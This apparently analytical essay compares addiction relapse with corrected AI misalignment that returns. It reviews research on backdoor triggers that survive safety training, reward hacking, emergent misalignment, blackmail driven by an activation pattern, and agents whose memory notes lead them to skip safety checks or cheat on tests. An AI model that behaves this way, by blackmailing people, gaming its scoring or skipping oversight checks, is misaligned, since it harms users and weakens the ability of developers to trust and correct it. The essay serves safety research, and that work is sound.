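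Some behaviours survive correction. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared. In some conditions the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, Hubinger's team planted the trigger on purpose, and an accidental fault might be easier to remove.

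Tice and colleagues found that tendencies from a model's initial training can also last. After identical fine-tuning, a model whose initial training text included extra material about well-behaved AI systems chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on ordinary text. Extra material about badly behaved AI systems did not have a lasting bad effect. The model trained on it chose misaligned actions slightly more often than the ordinary model before fine-tuning (51% compared with 45%), but less often afterwards. Early exposure to bad examples may sometimes make a fault easier to correct.

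The evidence on relearning is mixed. Huang and colleagues' models relearned a reversed behaviour faster if they had received more of the original training, but the models that He and colleagues corrected became misaligned more slowly than an untouched model. He and colleagues' main test used ordinary open-ended questions, so even PEARL's low rates do not show whether a code-like format would still bring out the old behaviour. Correction often leaves some effect of the original training, but how much depends on the method.

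### Whether the suppression depends on its setting

The largest effect comes from a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat to get high scores in training. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like requests removed misalignment from chat-like tests. On some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent rather than just answering questions, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained.

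A model that behaves well after safety training but still misbehaves on agent tasks resembles a patient who does well in the clinic and relapses at home. Similarity to the setting where the model learned to cheat may bring the behavior back, or the safety training may not have carried over to any agent tasks, including those unlike that setting. Rat researchers separate these explanations by testing some animals in a third, unfamiliar setting. Model researchers could do the same with tasks that resemble neither the original training nor the correction.

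The original learning can also depend on its setting. In a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and not corrected, prompts that evoked coding raised the share of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, about threefold. After correction, a code-like format raised it about tenfold. If the ratio really grew, the correction worked less well in the old setting than elsewhere, as the premise requires. But the tenfold figure comes from very few answers, and the two tests may not have used the same prompts.

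### Whether inputs like the original training bring the behaviour back

Code-like formats and mentions of fishing can bring out misalignment in models trained on related bad examples. It is harder to predict which inputs will count as similar. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Throughout training, they instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

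The researchers then asked each model its name, using the answer format from the 90 examples. The models nearly always answered "Hitler" with the instruction and almost never without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the answer at a substantial rate. An instruction to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some separately trained copies, but others gave the answer about 90% of the time.

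The results are good evidence that triggers can be hard to predict. They are weaker evidence about what survives correction, because these models received the extra instruction during the bad training rather than a correction afterwards.

The argument supports only a modest conclusion, that a corrected model may still fail outside the setting where it was corrected. MacDiarmid's result is already an example. A developer therefore has good reason to test a corrected model in other settings, but can't use the argument to estimate how often the model will fail there.

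### Whether models have a counterpart to stress

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide the nearest candidate. They recorded the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it processed short stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and used the recordings to calculate a pattern for each emotion. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and to exploit flaws in how a task was scored.

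The researchers changed the model's activity directly, which is more like injecting a rat's brain with CRF than exposing it to a stressor. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which inputs that increased activity associated with pain never led a model to choose a harmful option, but directly strengthening that activity often did. The same survey reports that repeated rejection made a model perform worse on its task without any direct intervention, but this is not the return of a corrected behaviour.

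These patterns may also not represent a state of the model at all. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) points out that Claude used the same patterns for its own character, the user and people in stories. Williams argues that existing tests do not adequately distinguish a state that works like pleasure or distress from a preference or a role the model is playing. A pattern can affect behaviour under any of these interpretations, so developers can study it without settling the question. But nobody has shown that a stressful input revives a behaviour that training had removed, so the idea that models have a counterpart to stress-triggered relapse is still speculation.

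### Why a fixed model can still fail late

In rats, responses to drug cues grow during abstinence, an effect called incubation. A released model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until someone trains it again, so its tendency to revert cannot grow with time alone.

A first failure can still come long after release. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.4% of requests in a certain format, and one request in 1,000 uses that format. The model will misbehave about four times per million requests. The chance of at least one failure is about 4% in the first 10,000 requests and 98% in the first million. Someone who saw only the date of the first failure might think the model had deteriorated, even though its risk per request had not changed.

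A model could also respond to a date in its input, if its training had linked certain dates to certain behaviour. The date would then act as a cue, but this is speculation about corrected models.

### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Finding in people or animals | Possible counterpart in a model | Evidence for the counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Smokers are more likely to lapse when cigarettes or other smokers are present | A topic, format or phrase from the bad training | 0.41% misaligned answers in a code-like format after correction; much higher rates when bad and good examples were mixed | Supported, but the measured effect after correction is small |
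| Old setting | Rats resume drug seeking where they took the drug; evidence in people is mostly about craving | The kind of task in which the model learned the behaviour | Up to 70% of misalignment remained on some agent tasks after chat-like correction | Supported, but the old setting may not be the cause |
| Renewed exposure | Rats usually resume a drug faster than they first learned to take it | Further training on the bad examples | Behaviour returned after supervised correction, but hardly at all after PEARL on insecure code | Supported for some methods; relearning is not always faster |
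| Stress | Stressful memories increase craving; their effect on relapse is less certain | Pressure, conflict or repeated rejection in the input | These can change behaviour, but no test shows that they revive a corrected one | Speculative |
| Passage of time | Cue responses can grow for weeks, while the overall risk of relapse usually falls | None in a model with fixed weights | Weights do not change between training runs | No counterpart, except in systems that store or learn something new |

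A person's first drink after treatment may be more like a bad answer the model has already begun than like renewed training. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of an answer, which is why practice on half-finished bad answers was useful in their own correction method. In both cases, it matters whether the person or model can stop after a bad start. The causes differ, since guilt and the effects of alcohol can keep a person drinking but play no part in how a model continues a sentence.

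### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model has no HPA axis and does not develop tolerance or go through withdrawal. In people, withdrawal is a reason to use a drug again even when no cue is present, and lost tolerance can make a single lapse fatal. Treatments aimed at these two risks therefore offer developers little guidance.

Craving has no established counterpart in AI models, even those whose behaviour resembles an addiction. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a slot machine on which players lost an average of 10% of each bet. When the models could choose their bets, they often bet a larger share of their money after losing, a pattern clinicians look for in gamblers. The researchers use "addiction-like" only for the behaviour, and do not suggest that the models experience craving or withdrawal.

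Drug seeking is central to addiction. A person can phone a dealer, cross a city and spend rent money on heroin. In a chat service, however, users and developers choose most of a model's inputs, so they determine how often it receives a trigger. Developers can also block some inputs altogether, but a clinic cannot block triggers for a patient who has gone home.

Developers can also run experiments that would be impossible with patients. They can give one copy of a corrected model a suspected trigger and another copy a neutral input, then repeat the comparison thousands of times with fresh copies so that no test affects the next. This avoids the selection problem that makes relapse curves hard to interpret. But copying does not help developers find an unknown trigger. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who has not seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and that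 searching all possible cues may be impractical.

If developers know the old setting, they can correct the model there, as He and colleagues did with planted hints and Mai and Kaczér did with sentences from the bad training set. They can also generate thousands of versions of that setting, while a therapist can take a patient to only one or two bars. This advantage is much smaller when nobody knows where a fault came from.

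Human relapse rates do not apply to models. A relapse rate is a share of people, whereas a misalignment rate is a share of answers, which a developer can raise or lower by changing the questions. The closest equivalent to a group of patients is a set of models trained separately on the same data, such as the copies that responded differently from one another to the instruction to be funny. But the share of those models that fail depends on the training method and the test, and is unrelated to how many people return to heroin.

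### An agent with lasting memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, so their behaviour can change while their weights stay fixed. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do harmless coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

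The researchers loaded these notes into new sessions with high-stakes simulated tasks. Without notes, the agents skipped a necessary check before acting less than 1% of the time. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 66–81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35–58% of the time. Notes from coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks, so the new task did not have to resemble the old one.

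In another experiment, agents wrote notes while properly updating outdated software tests. They then faced programming problems they could pass only by violating the instructions. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

The risk can also grow as memory accumulates. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave office assistants the same 40 requests after different amounts of harmless stored history. It counted violations that occurred only with memory, such as revealing one patient's details to another. The rate generally rose with the amount of history, reaching 30–50% in some systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at about 10–20% in a system that favoured recent ones. The requests were chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

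The rising curve resembles incubation, but the cause is different. Incubation happens while an animal goes without the drug, whereas these agents kept receiving new material. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the history, so the content of the agents' memory mattered more than its order. Developers can also delete the memory and test the agent again.

Neither team trained a behaviour into a model and then corrected it, so their results show that memory can produce unsafe behaviour, but not that it can bring back a corrected fault. Still, a corrected model could conceivably write a note to its memory that later triggers the old fault, and a test without memory would miss this.

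### A model that keeps learning

A model that keeps learning after release may soon differ from the version that was tested. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe as they learned from their own experience over up to 800 steps, even when that experience was harmless. Experience of refusing requests reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse too much.

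*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) assumes that a model undergoing further fine-tuning is pulled back towards its state before safety training. It finds that some training examples contribute more than others to the loss of safety, so developers might limit the damage by leaving those out. However, Tice and colleagues found no drift after 1.9 million harmless conversations.

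If retrained models do tend to revert, they could drift back to how they were before they learned the fault, whereas a person who relapses returns to a habit learned through drug use. Time matters for a continuously trained model because of what it learns in the meantime, so developers would need to repeat their tests as the model changes.

### An agent that chooses its own surroundings

An agent that browses the web, opens files and picks its next task chooses some of its own inputs, so one of its decisions could lead it to a trigger that no user supplied. This is a little like a former drinker choosing a route that passes a bar, an example of what Marlatt called "apparently irrelevant decisions".

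Some agents also change their own instructions and tools. *SEABench* (2026) studies the later failures these changes cause. In one example, an agent that had modified its setup disclosed unnecessary access information, unlike an otherwise matching agent that could not modify itself.

In Lee and colleagues' gambling experiments, most of the risk of bankruptcy appeared only when the model could choose repeatedly, so a test of a single decision would have missed it. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers set its bet, 5% when it chose one bet and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose a new bet every round, with the same $70 maximum.

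None of these experiments shows a model seeking out the conditions of its earlier bad training. Researchers could test for this by offering a choice of tasks to a corrected model and to one that never had the fault. If the corrected model chose tasks like the bad training more often than the other model did, even when they offered no advantage, that would resemble drug seeking. Until someone finds this, the idea that a corrected model would seek out its old triggers is speculation.

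### Whether learning theory would predict the same without addiction

Rats that have worked for food or sugar also show renewal, so it does not require a drug. Faster relearning occurs in AI models too. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on German and then switched them abruptly to French. When the models later learned German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been exposed to it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the models' earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held the traces of German.

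*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) tested for renewal in small models built around attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of its input. Qiao first paired a cue with an outcome in one context, then presented the cue without the outcome in another. On returning to the first context, models with softmax attention, the type used in most large language models, showed renewal of 39–44%. These models keep the original pairing available, so the old context can retrieve it. Most models whose memory instead corrects stored associations after each error showed no renewal beyond the separate effects of the cue and the context.

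Qiao also looked for recovery without a change of context. Some models at first appeared to recover by 8% or more after a series of unrelated items, but with proper controls the largest rise was 0.29%. These models learned within a single input, with fixed weights, so the results do not directly predict what happens after corrective fine-tuning. But the results show that renewal depends on whether a system keeps the old information, and that renewal can occur in a network without anything like addiction.

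An even simpler account may explain much of the evidence on language models. Corrective training covers only some inputs, and a model may behave badly on the others. Like learning theory, this account predicts that correction across more settings should help. The two differ on how the old setting compares with unfamiliar ones that resemble neither the bad training nor the correction. Learning theory predicts that the behaviour will return most strongly in the old setting, as it does in rats. If lack of coverage is the whole explanation, the old setting should be no worse than other settings the correction missed.

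The predictions that depend on addiction itself, through craving, withdrawal, the body's stress system and lost tolerance, have little or no support in models. Drugs may also make ordinary learning effects last longer. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats' alcohol seeking stayed stable over repeated renewal tests, while sugar seeking tended to decline. A developer estimating how long a corrected behaviour might persist has no reason to assume that a language model behaves more like the rats trained with alcohol than like those trained with sugar.
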